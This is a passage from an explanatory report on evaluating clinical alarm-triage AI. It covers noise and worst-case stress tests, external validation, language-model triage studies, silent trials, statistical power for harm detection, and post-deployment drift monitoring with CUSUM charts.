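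Those percentages are doubtful. By the paper's own formula, a tester needs at least 299 variations per patient to conclude with 95% confidence that a score moves the right way in fewer than 1% of them, and the paper reports using 30. But even one reversal in a plausible patient is worth investigating, and the test could have found it before the score came into use.

### Adding realistic faults

A corruption test adds sensor faults to recordings of true alarms and counts how many of these alarms the model suppresses. The faults don't change the patient's condition, so the expert labels still apply. At the worst noise levels, even an expert could not read the signal, and a model passes if it retains or defers the alarm. The test should include noisy channels as well as missing ones, since noise reduced the physics-informed network's performance more than missing channels did.

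An arbitrary noise level can make almost any model look robust or fragile, so the severity of the test noise should come from real faults. A hospital can collect stretches of signal from slipped finger clips, loose electrodes and restless patients, and measure how strong the noise is and how long it lasts. It can then add these stretches to clean recordings at the same strength. The noise has to go into the raw signal because later filtering may remove it and rescaling may enlarge it. Movement often disturbs the ECG and the finger sensor together, so some tests should corrupt both at once.

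The results also need weights, because severe faults are rare. Here is an invented example:

| Noise | Share of all recordings | Share of recordings during emergencies | True alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 75% | 4% |
| Heavy | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Severe | 1% | 10% | 40% |

When noise is weighted by how often it occurs across all recordings, the model suppresses 4.7% of true alarms, barely more than with ordinary noise. But noise is different during emergencies, when patients may struggle for breath or have a seizure and staff may be moving them. When the weights come from emergencies instead, the model suppresses 8.5% of true alarms. A hospital that measured noise during quiet hours would underestimate this loss by almost half.

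### Searching for the worst small change

Testing with random noise measures how often a model fails under ordinary faults. A worst-case search looks for any small change to an ECG that makes the model suppress a true alarm. Software calculates how p changes with each reading (the gradient), shifts every reading slightly in the direction that lowers p, and repeats this within a fixed limit.

Small shifts can have a large combined effect because the input is long. A ten-second recording with four channels contains 10,000 readings. Suppose that a shift of one standard deviation in any one reading changes z, the number from which the model calculates p, by 0.02. If software shifts every reading by 0.01 standard deviations in whichever direction lowers z, z falls by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. An alarm with a p of 0.5 then drops to 0.12, below a threshold of 1/6. If the shifts have random directions,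 they mostly cancel out and p typically changes by only 0.005, so a model can pass every noise test and still have this weakness.

The weakness may not matter on a ward. Loose electrodes do not produce 10,000 tiny shifts tailored to a particular network, and the monitor's filters would remove many of the patterns a search finds. An attacker who could alter the signal this precisely might also be able to switch off the alarm. The search is more relevant if it allows only changes that a body or an electrode could produce, such as slow drift or a slightly different electrode position. The hospital can then use it to identify true alarms that may be close to being lost, and look for similar real recordings. Even if the search finds nothing, a harmful change may still exist.

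Pias and colleagues warn that training a clinical model to resist small changes could make it less sensitive to real changes in the patient. At the extreme, a model that gives every patient the same score is perfectly stable but detects nothing. Any stability test therefore also needs a directional test, which checks that the model's output changes in the right direction when the patient's condition changes.

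### Leaving out a hospital or a monitor brand

External validation tests a model on patients from a site that contributed no training data. With recordings from five hospitals, a developer can train on four, test on the fifth and repeat until each hospital has been the test site once. The worst of the five results matters more than the average, because a hospital considering the model may resemble the one where it performed worst. If several hospitals share a monitor brand, leaving out one hospital still leaves its brand in the training data, so the developer also needs to run a separate round that leaves out each brand in turn.

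*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports a recent measurement of the loss in performance on external data, though for predicting death in patients with serious neurological illness and not for alarms. The AUC was 0.841 on held-out patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and 0.801 on patients from eICU. The chance that the model ranked a survivor as higher risk than a patient who died was thus a quarter higher on eICU, at 19.9% compared with 15.9%. Only 30.3% of the external patients it classified as high risk died.

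The drop in AUC can understate the effect on alarms. If an unfamiliar brand of monitor halves every p, the order of the alarms stays the same, and so does the AUC. But with a threshold of 1/6, the model now suppresses every true alarm that would have had a p between 1/6 and 1/3. Testers should fix the threshold before they open the new hospital's data, and report the true-alarm loss at that threshold.

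Tests that leave out one hospital also need enough true alarms from each site. If a model misses 5 of 100 true alarms at the hospital left out, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so its performance there could be better or much worse than a 4% miss rate elsewhere. VTaC doesn't identify hospitals or monitor brands, so a manufacturer or hospital group would have to use its own recordings to run this test for ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarms.

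### Language models that triage written alerts

Language models can sort alerts that arrive as text or as single readings from home. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung et al., 2026) tested Sentinel, a system that looks up a patient's records and then assesses home readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight. Sentinel identified 23 of the 24 readings that clinicians had classed as emergencies by majority vote (exact 95% interval for sensitivity, 79% to 99.9%). The study excluded 33 of its 500 readings because the clinicians' votes were tied. All its authors worked for Sentinel's developer, AnsibleHealth.

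Kim and colleagues also assessed 100 readings five times each. Sentinel gave the same priority all five times for 83 readings, so the priority of the other 17 depended partly on chance. Any language model needs this test, because it can be right on one run and wrong on the next. The system took a median of 94.5 seconds per reading, which is fast enough when an emergency means contacting the patient within an hour, but far too slow for ventricular tachycardia.

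A high overall agreement rate can hide serious errors. Of Sentinel's ratings, 95.9% were within one level of the clinicians', but an emergency rated one level too low could wait up to 24 hours for a response instead of 60 minutes. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) recommends explicitly measuring missed emergencies and whether errors rate urgency too high or too low.

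A more demanding test uses many versions of the same case. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service this way in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote each case with and without measurements such as laboratory results, then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included an "anchoring" remark that might bias the rating. In their main set, the service rated 33 of 64 emergency messages (52%) too low.

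That percentage comes from only two illnesses, in patients who were still getting worse. The service underrated 28 of 32 messages about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It underrated none of the 128 messages about textbook cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Across all six illnesses, it underrated 17% of messages.

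In its asthma answers, the service went wrong by treating the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. But the measurements included raised carbon dioxide, which together with poor airflow and low oxygen pointed to approaching respiratory failure. Adding measurements did not always help. The service underrated 5 of the 16 ketoacidosis messages with measurements and none of the 16 without them, and its explanations cited normal results as reassuring.

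Race, gender and obstacles to care had no clear effect on how often the service rated urgent cases too low. In borderline cases, the anchoring remark raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. A test with only one wording per case would have missed this effect.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same messages and suggests that much of the problem lay in the threshold for referral. The researchers asked several models for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for a recommendation. Even GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked the cases well. When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it identified roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. The other models shown identified 94% to 100% of emergencies without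 that instruction, but the 64 messages covered only two illnesses.

The threshold does not fully explain the service's missed emergencies, because at the same rate of unnecessary referrals it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow. Yamin and colleagues could not test the original version of the service, which is no longer available. Models also differed in how closely they followed a stated penalty, and some small ones hardly responded to it. A hospital should therefore test a language model at several penalties and check that its decisions change accordingly.

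A stress test should not rely on the model's stated confidence to choose which cases to review. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 emergencies that chatbots rated too low. The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23, so a rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a nurse would have caught none of them.

A different design makes part of the system easier to test. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which a language model only extracts symptoms from a patient's message, and fixed rules decide whether those symptoms are an emergency. Testers can check the rules directly to see whether adding a danger sign ever lowers the priority. They still need reworded messages to see whether the language model misses a symptom.

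### Choosing the tests

The tests complement one another, but none of them covers the delivery of an alarm to a nurse's phone. Testing that requires a check of the live alarm route.

| Test | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records | Frequent errors on familiar patients and equipment | Failures in rare emergencies or at new hospitals |
| Synthetic dangerous patients | No response to a dangerous vital sign | How often the failure would occur in real patients |
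| Directional test | A lower priority for a sicker patient | Scores that move the right way but stay too low |
| Corruption test | True alarms lost to known sensor faults | Faults that nobody has recorded |
| Worst-case search | True alarms that a tiny change could suppress | Whether such a change would ever occur on a ward |
| Hospital or brand left out | Dependence on local patients, practice or equipment | Problems at sites unlike any in the data, and later drift |
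| Reworded and repeated messages | Priorities that depend on wording or chance | Illnesses missing from the test cases |

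## Silent trials and clinical trials

Stress tests use stored recordings, which a computer can read in full and in order. On a ward, signals arrive late, drop out or change format. A silent trial tests a model under these conditions by running it on live patient data while hiding its output from staff, so it cannot affect care.

A model's performance can change a great deal in a silent trial. In *The silent trial* (2022), a model that detected blocked kidneys in images of infants had an AUC of 0.90 in earlier tests but 0.50, no better than chance, on live patients. The researchers found differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was blocked and in the image format. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two new silent datasets.

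### Running a silent trial

The hospital first connects the model to the live data it would use after launch, while every alarm sounds as before. For each alarm, the system records when the signals arrived, what the model would have done and how long the decision took. It also logs every failure, such as a missing channel or a crash, because leaving failed cases out of the results would make the model look more reliable than it is.

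Experts then review alarms without knowing what the model decided. They focus on cases where the model and staff disagreed, such as an alarm that the model would have suppressed but that led a nurse to start treatment. They also need to review a sample of the other alarms the model would have suppressed, because the staff and the model can miss the same emergency.

*How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a protocol of this kind for a deterioration model in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. Medical trainees who are not treating the patient scan a code at the bedside and enter their own estimate of the patient's risk. A tablet then shows them the model's estimate, which they can correct and comment on. Entering their own estimate first prevents the model's score from influencing it. Comparing their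 answers before and after they see the score also shows how much it changes their minds.

The Toronto protocol runs for six months so that rare events have time to occur. A trial of an alarm filter would need a similar period because life-threatening VT alarms are rare.

The hospital should write its stopping rules before the trial starts. The rules might be to reject any model version that would have suppressed a life-threatening alarm, to pause if the data feed fails for more than a set time, and to consider launch only after experts have reviewed a fixed number of alarms. The team can stop for a failure at any time. But if it could also declare success in any week when the results looked good, an unsafe model would have many chances to pass by luck. Changing the model restarts the count, since the earlier alarms tested a different version.

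### What live data reveal

*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a 90-day silent trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Every 30 minutes, the model used up to 550 items from each intensive care patient's record to predict critical deterioration, defined as resuscitation, connection to a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline or the unplanned insertion of a breathing tube. The team had fixed the alert threshold using older records.

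| | Stored records, 2021–2022 | Live patients, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected 1 to 24 hours ahead | 80% | 73% |
| Alerts per patient-day | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Admissions with an alert in which the model detected the first event | 11% | 12% |

The live trial covered 1,005 patients and 99 events. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 81%, so the drop from 80% could be due to chance. The hospital's existing rule-based tool detected 39% of the same events, and staff detected 23% in meetings held every 12 hours to identify high-risk patients.

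The model tended to miss events early in a patient's stay. Half of the missed events happened within about 25 hours of admission, whereas half of the detected ones happened after more than 150 hours. A hospital could therefore keep other safeguards in place for new patients.

The trial also exposed technical faults. Requests for data sometimes failed, and the model then used the last available values, if any. A full round of predictions took a median of 8 minutes, but 18 rounds took more than 30 minutes, by which time the next round was due. Such delays matter little for a model that predicts events hours ahead, but an alarm filter must work within seconds. In a speed test of the Toronto system, signals took a median of 4.6 seconds to pass through the software, but the slowest tenth took more than a minute.

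Stored records can also hide delays in data entry. A nurse might measure a patient's blood pressure at 10:00 and type it in at 10:20. An analysis of old records could give the model that reading at 10:00, but on the ward the model would not receive it until 10:20.

A silent trial measures the real number of alerts, but the average of 0.21 alerts per patient-day gives a two-day stay the same weight as a two-month stay. Multiplying it by the unit's 96 patients would not give a reliable daily total. Only 4% of the alerts came 1 to 24 hours before an event, so staff would have received about 25 alerts for each one that correctly warned of deterioration.

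The trial should test the complete alert policy, including any muting of repeat alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a model whose AUC fell to 0.53 when the researchers simulated muting. Early false alerts had probably silenced later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. Scoring each prediction separately would have missed this drop.

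### What hidden output cannot show

In a silent trial, nurses hear every alarm at its original priority, so the trial cannot show how they would respond to an alarm that the AI had ranked low. They might check the patient anyway or ignore the alarm, as many students ignored unreliable warnings in experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

Patient outcomes in a silent trial can also make suppression look safer than it is, because nurses still hear the alarms that the model would have suppressed and treat the emergencies. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether each of those alarms needed a response, not whether the patient came to harm.

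The Philadelphia model adds alerts and suppresses none. No silent trial of a model that suppresses bedside alarms appears to have been published, so the evidence on live performance comes from a less risky use of AI.

### Switching on in stages

After a successful silent trial, a hospital can increase the model's influence in stages. On one ward, staff might first see its ranking next to the original alarms, all of which still sound. If response times to critical alarms stay the same, the hospital could let the model lower the priority of one alarm type that seldom signals an emergency. Later, the model could silence those alarms, but they would stay visible on the bedside screen and any nurse could turn the sound back on. Each stage needs its own stopping rules, and all the original alarms should return automatically if the model fails.

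Keeping the original alarms available makes mistakes easier to correct, but staff may still miss the mistakes because a silent message on a screen can go unread on a busy shift. The hospital should measure how often staff open these messages before counting them as a safeguard.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, introduced the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into a widely used electronic record system, in stages. According to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review, a committee at the group's main hospital first checked how often alerts fired and whether they concerned the right patients. The committee found the tool too sensitive and adjusted it, then set three alert levels. The group later extended the system to ten other hospitals.

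### Trials that add an alert

Nearly all the clinical evidence concerns models that add an alert. If such a model misses a patient, the bedside monitor still sounds and the patient is about as well protected as before, unless staff have come to rely on the new alert. If a suppression model misses a patient, it silences an alarm that would have sounded. A trial of an added alert can therefore show that a model helps staff find sick patients, but not that suppressing alarms is safe.

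A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* examined RWJBarnabas's alert system, which uses the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI). The index combines 31 items from the patient's record and updates every 15 minutes. When the score exceeds 60, the system messages the phones of the rapid response team, critical care staff who assess deteriorating patients (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. The comparison group was high-risk patients treated before the launch.

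| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Rapid response team called | 25.3% | 37.5% |

The raw death rates correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death. After adjustment for differences in patients' risk, the fall was 18%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the alerts drove this reduction, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls. Other changes in care over the same period could also have contributed. If the new system led staff to measure patients more often, more people with milder illness might also have crossed the threshold of 60 and been counted as high-risk. That would have lowered the death rate in this group even if the alerts had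 saved nobody.

Stronger designs compare patients treated during the same period. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a warning system based on nurses' notes and measurements. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a smaller, non-randomised study of 2,740 patients. Its model also created alerts for the comparison group but did not send them, so researchers could identify patients in both groups whom the model flagged as at risk.

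Hospitals that cannot randomise can use regression discontinuity, which compares patients who scored just above an alert threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only one triggers the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method to study the Epic index in four units. In principle, the method could also compare alarms just above and just below a suppression threshold. It would reveal little about confident errors, such as Ramachandran's missed asystole, because their scores lie far from the threshold.

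### A "confirmatory trial" on past records

DeepiCARS is a Korean device that predicts whether intensive care patients will have a cardiac arrest within 12 hours. Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026) report a "confirmatory trial" of it in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*. They applied the model to existing records of 107 patients who had an arrest and 107 matched patients who did not, so the trial was neither silent nor clinical in the sense used here. The AUC was 0.943, which met the target set in advance.

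The team also tested the model on records of 30,487 admissions at another hospital and compared it with SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. When both produced about 0.34 alarms per bed-day, DeepiCARS was above its threshold at 80% of the observation times in the 12 hours before an arrest, compared with 50% for SOFA.

Those figures look less impressive when the arrests are separated by type. About 77% of the "arrests" were deaths without attempted resuscitation, and the records could not show how many followed a decision to withdraw treatment. The AUC was 0.980 for these deaths but 0.870 for arrests in which staff attempted resuscitation, where an early warning would probably help most. The 0.870 was still well above SOFA's 0.742.

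The results also depend on which observations count as negative examples. The main analysis left out observations made more than 12 hours before an arrest in the same patient. When these were counted as false alarms, the share of above-threshold observations followed by an arrest within 12 hours fell from 33% to 13%. Patients first crossed the threshold a median of 81 hours before their arrest. The model can evidently recognise very sick patients, but an alarm that starts three days before an arrest gives a nurse little idea of when to act.

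Two of the five authors work for VUNO, which makes the device. Gim and colleagues propose no alarm threshold, and they say that only a prospective study could show whether the device improves outcomes.

### A study that removed alarms

Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, tested removal, although with fixed rules and no machine learning. They reprogrammed the monitors in a 36-bed intensive care unit and a 26-bed cardiac unit at Stanford's children's hospital. The team's 2022 poster, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience*, lists the rules. The lower a child's oxygen saturation, the sooner the alarm sounded:

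| Oxygen saturation | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 80–89% | 60 seconds |
| 70–79% | 30 seconds |
| 60–69% | 15 seconds |
| Below 60% | None |

Staff chose settings to suit each child, because some heart conditions keep oxygen saturation at 75% to 85% even when the child is stable. The team also raised the limits for extra heartbeats and breathing rate.

The median number of alarms per patient-day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the cardiac unit. In a 2026 summary, Philips, which makes patient monitors, gave the reduction after two years as 74%. The averages on the poster fell somewhat less, from 19.1 to 6.2 alarms in intensive care and from 25.7 to 8.7 in the cardiac unit, probably because a few patients still set off many alarms.

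Rapid response calls, emergency transfers and resuscitations did not increase in either unit. Nurses said they could respond to alarms more easily. But families tended to report more alarms and worse sleep after the change, which the team thinks may reflect the COVID-19 pandemic and a different mix of patients. The team first counted alarms in summer 2019 and did the second count in autumn 2020. Differences between the two periods large enough to distort the family surveys could also have hidden harm from the change.

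The breathing-rate alarm sounded only above 100 breaths a minute, and a separate alarm sounded below 3. A child breathing five times a minute would have triggered neither, so staff would have had to rely on the oxygen alarm or on seeing the child.

Even so, these oxygen rules are less drastic than suppression by a model. If a child's saturation stays at 85%, the alarm sounds after a minute, but if a model misclassifies a real emergency as noise, it may silence the alarm for the whole episode.

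### Why "no increase in harm" can mean little

Serious harm is rare, so a small study can easily miss a large increase. Let r₁ be the rate of serious events before alarms are removed, r₂ the rate afterwards, and T the number of patient-days in each group. If events occur independently, the variance of each count equals its average. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is then:

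√((r₁ + r₂) / T)

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of finding one, a study needs a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for T gives:

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

For a rise from 1 to 2 events per 1,000 patient-days, T = 7.84 × 0.003 / 0.001², or about 23,500 patient-days in each group. Smaller increases and rarer events require far more.

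| Events per 1,000 patient-days | Patient-days needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 rising to 2 | 23,500 |
| 1 rising to 1.5 | 78,500 |
| 1 rising to 1.1 | 1.65 million |
| 0.1 rising to 0.2 | 235,000 |

If removing alarms doubled the risk, a study with 2,000 patient-days in each group would have, on average, two events before the change and four after it. In about 27% of such studies, the second count would be no higher than the first by chance. Even no events before and five after would not be a statistically significant difference.

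Yang and colleagues counted alarms for only four weeks at a time, but compared emergencies over a full year before and after the change. If every bed were full, the two units together would supply about 22,600 patient-days a year, close to the 23,500 needed to detect a doubling in emergencies from 1 per 1,000. The chance of detecting it would be about 55% with data from the intensive care unit alone and about 43% with data from the cardiac unit alone. The study therefore offers some reassurance about a large increase in common emergencies, but almost none about a 10% increase or rare deaths.

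Researchers would do better to state in advance how much extra harm a trial could rule out. If the true rate stays at 1 event per 1,000 patient-days, ruling out one extra event per 1,000 patient-days takes about 15,700 patient-days in each group. Ruling out one extra event per 10,000 takes about 1.6 million. Trials that assign whole wards need more, because patients on the same ward share staff and equipment.

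Researchers can also measure an outcome more common than death, such as the time until someone reaches a patient with a critical alarm. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends a similar approach for silent trials, using an early outcome linked to the one that matters. A trial can detect a difference in delays more easily than a difference in deaths, but finding no delay among retained alarms doesn't show whether patients with suppressed alarms waited longer. Researchers must therefore measure the time from when the dangerous condition begins, whether or not an alarm sounds.

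### Testing suppression directly

A direct test would randomly assign wards either to let the model suppress alarms or to keep every alarm. The model would also run silently on the wards that keep every alarm, much as Mount Sinai's model created alerts that it did not send. Researchers would then know which alarms the model would have suppressed on those wards.

Comparing only the days on which the model would suppress an alarm could make the trial much smaller. Suppose these are 10% of patient-days, serious events normally occur at the same rate on all days, 1 per 1,000 patient-days, and suppression doubles that rate on the affected days. Across all patient-days, the rate rises only from 1 to 1.1 per 1,000, so the trial needs 1.65 million patient-days in each group. Comparing only the affected days requires 23,500 of them in each group, which takes 235,000 patient-days per group to collect.

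The narrower comparison omits any benefit to other patients from a quieter ward, so the trial should also report results for all patients. Later alarms may also differ between the groups once suppression has changed a patient's care. Researchers can limit this problem by following each patient from the first alarm that the model suppressed or would have suppressed.

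## Monitoring a triage model in use

Patients, devices and routines on a ward keep changing after a trial ends. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) lists changes in patients' characteristics, clinical protocols and data quality among the causes of drift, a change over time that alters how well a model performs. For example, a triage model that passed every test in March could suppress true alarms in October because the hospital has bought different electrodes.

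*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI said they did some evaluation or monitoring after launch in 2024. 58% did so for all or most of their models, and another 18% didn't know. The survey asked about checks with the hospital's or health system's own data, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. A single check after launch would count, and the figures also cover models for billing and scheduling, so the share of hospitals that continuously monitor a model used for urgent warnings could be much lower.

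Manufacturers seldom plan for surveillance of their AI tools after deployment. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had such a plan. Meanwhile, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

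### Inputs, outputs, outcomes and delivery

Checking the model's inputs is the quickest form of monitoring because it needs no expert labels. Each day, software can count the alarms that lack a pulse channel, measure the noise on each signal and list any monitor with a new software version. The noise measurement can reveal a finger clip that has slipped off but still sends noise, which a count of missing channels would not detect. Input checks cannot show whether a change does any harm, because a new brand of sensor, for example, might alter every signal slightly without changing any of the model's decisions.

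The main output to track is the share of alarms suppressed. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a dashboard for a model that suppressed reminders about shingles vaccination. The dashboard showed the percentage suppressed and the daily number of alerts, and staff could examine the logs if the numbers were unusual.

The hospital needs to know what share of alarms the model suppresses for each ward and alarm type. Suppose asystole alarms make up 2% of all alarms, and a fault causes the model to suppress 90% of them instead of 40%. The overall share suppressed rises by only one percentage point, which the hospital could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

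A sudden change in output does not always come from the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. In April 2023, staff suddenly began to override an alert about isolating infected patients much more often, mostly at one site. Technicians found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. The increase came around the time the group ended universal masking for COVID-19. A chart of the totals showed when the problem began, but the team had to interview staff to learn why.

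Statistical software can search alarm counts for sudden changes. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison in which six methods all found known malfunctions in four decision support systems. But these methods cannot detect errors that leave the counts unchanged. For example, if a model starts to suppress 20 more true alarms a week and 20 fewer false ones, the number suppressed stays the same.

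A hospital can also track patient outcomes, which are closer to what matters, by counting the cardiac arrests and emergency transfers that followed a suppressed or low-ranked alarm. IHI, a US healthcare quality organisation, considers outcomes the best test of an AI tool's value, but notes that linking predictions to later events takes a lot of work. Serious events are also rare, and counting them misses patients whom a nurse happened to save.

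None of these checks shows that a retained alarm reached the right nurse, so the hospital has to monitor delivery separately. Even if every alarm is delivered correctly, the model may have ranked them incorrectly.

### When treatment makes a correct alert look false

Patient outcomes become a misleading measure of a model's accuracy as soon as staff act on its output. Suppose a deterioration model alerts staff to 100 patients, 40 of whom would have a cardiac arrest without treatment. Staff treat 90 of the 100, including 36 of the 40, and treatment prevents three quarters of the arrests. Nine treated patients and four untreated ones then have an arrest, so 13% of the alerts appear correct in the records, when the real figure was 40%.

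If staff had ignored every alert, the records would have shown the full 40%. If a hospital judged the model by this figure, the model would therefore appear to improve as nurses responded less.

The bias is reversed for patients the model ranks low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 such patients would deteriorate without treatment, but nurses notice 12 in time and treat them successfully. The records show only eight errors, so the low rank looks more than twice as safe as it was. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes both effects for a model that predicts readmission to hospital. When clinicians give extra care to patients with a high predicted risk, the model's positive predictions look less accurate than they are and its negative ones look more accurate.

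Only untreated patients have outcomes unaffected by treatment. In the first example, four of the ten untreated patients had an arrest, which matches the real risk of 40%. On a real ward the match would rarely be so close, because staff tend to leave healthier-looking patients untreated.

### Correcting for treatment

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a hospital can still monitor a model with untreated patients alone. It can take untreated patients with the same predicted risk, such as 20%, and check whether the share who have the event changes over time. Overall accuracy is unsuitable because the untreated group contains too many low-risk patients.

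This works under either of two assumptions. The simpler one is that, among patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This assumption fails if a nurse treats a patient because of a grey complexion that nobody recorded.

The alternative allows such decisions, provided the bias they cause stays constant. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 20% would have an event rate of 20% if none were treated, but nurses pick out the sicker ones for treatment, so the rate among the untreated is only 12%. If drift raises the true risk to 30% and the gap stays at eight points, the untreated rate rises to 22%. The hospital can see this ten-point rise without knowing the true risk. If nurses also become better at picking out the sicker patients and the gap widens to 16 points, the untreated rate rises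 only to 14%, and the hospital sees a rise of two points instead of ten. In one simulation, the power to detect drift fell by 30% when clinicians' judgement changed at the same time.

Heavy reliance on the model can also delay the detection of drift. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Detection took much longer when drift mainly affected high-risk patients, because so few of them remained untreated. When drift affected low-risk patients just as much, reliance on the model made little difference to detection time.

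Another remedy gives untreated patients extra weight. If staff leave only one in ten high-risk patients untreated, each untreated patient counts as ten. The weights are correct only if the hospital has recorded everything that affects both the decision to treat and the outcome. The method also fails if staff treat every patient of a given kind, because there are then no untreated patients to weight. Feng and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that this becomes more likely as a model becomes more accurate.

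Randomising treatment removes the need to guess why staff treated one patient and not another, but in the 2023 paper's simulations it sped up detection only in some cases. The best of the methods that corrected for treatment checked whether the model's predictions were overconfident in any chosen group of patients. It performed about equally well with and without randomisation. Monitoring that did not correct for treatment was the fastest method when risk changed for all patients, partly because treatment had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in other cases.

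A hospital might also want to know whether a model's predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the results. If the event rates under two predictions are a and b, their simplest formula for the number of cases needed in each group is:

N = 3.84 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²)

This gives about 1,900 cases per group for event rates of 2% and 3%, and about 220,000 for rates of 2.9% and 3%. Studies of these sizes have roughly an even chance of detecting the expected difference, because it would only just reach statistical significance. An 80% chance requires about twice as many cases.

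Neither kind of randomisation is acceptable for critical alarms, because it would mean deliberately ranking some emergencies low or leaving them untreated. Expert labels of the recordings avoid most of this problem for bedside alarms, as in VTaC, so hospitals need outcome corrections mainly for models that predict deterioration.

### A running chart of audited alarms

Suppose experts review 50 randomly chosen suppressed alarms a day. The hospital accepts that 0.5% of suppressed alarms may be true and wants to know quickly if the rate reaches 2%. In the earlier example of 7,000 suppressed alarms, that rise would mean 140 true alarms suppressed instead of 35. One day's sample is too small to detect this rise, because even at 2% it would contain only one true alarm on average and often none.

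A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from successive days. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the formula for monitoring surgical complications, and it works the same way for suppressed alarms. The score starts at zero and changes after each reviewed alarm:

- A true alarm adds ln(0.02 / 0.005) = 1.386.
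- A false alarm subtracts 0.015, because ln(0.98 / 0.995) = −0.015.
- If the result is below zero, the score returns to zero.

Each step measures how much better the higher rate explains the result than the lower one. A true alarm is four times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%, so it raises the score a lot. A false alarm is almost equally likely at either rate, so it barely changes the score. The floor at zero prevents a long good period from pushing the score so low that it would hide a later problem.

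This example uses a limit of 3. On Monday all 50 reviewed alarms are false and the score stays at zero. On Tuesday the 20th alarm is true, so the score jumps to 1.39 and then falls to 0.93 by the end of the day. One true alarm on Wednesday brings it to 1.57. On Thursday the reviewers find two more, and the second takes the score past 3. No day has more than two true alarms, so a hospital that looked at each day alone might dismiss them as bad luck.

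At a rate of 2%, the score rises by an average of 0.02 × 1.386 − 0.98 × 0.015, or about 0.013 per alarm. Reaching 3 should take roughly 230 reviewed alarms, or about five days. A fuller calculation that includes the floor and the size of the jumps gives about 200 alarms, or four days.

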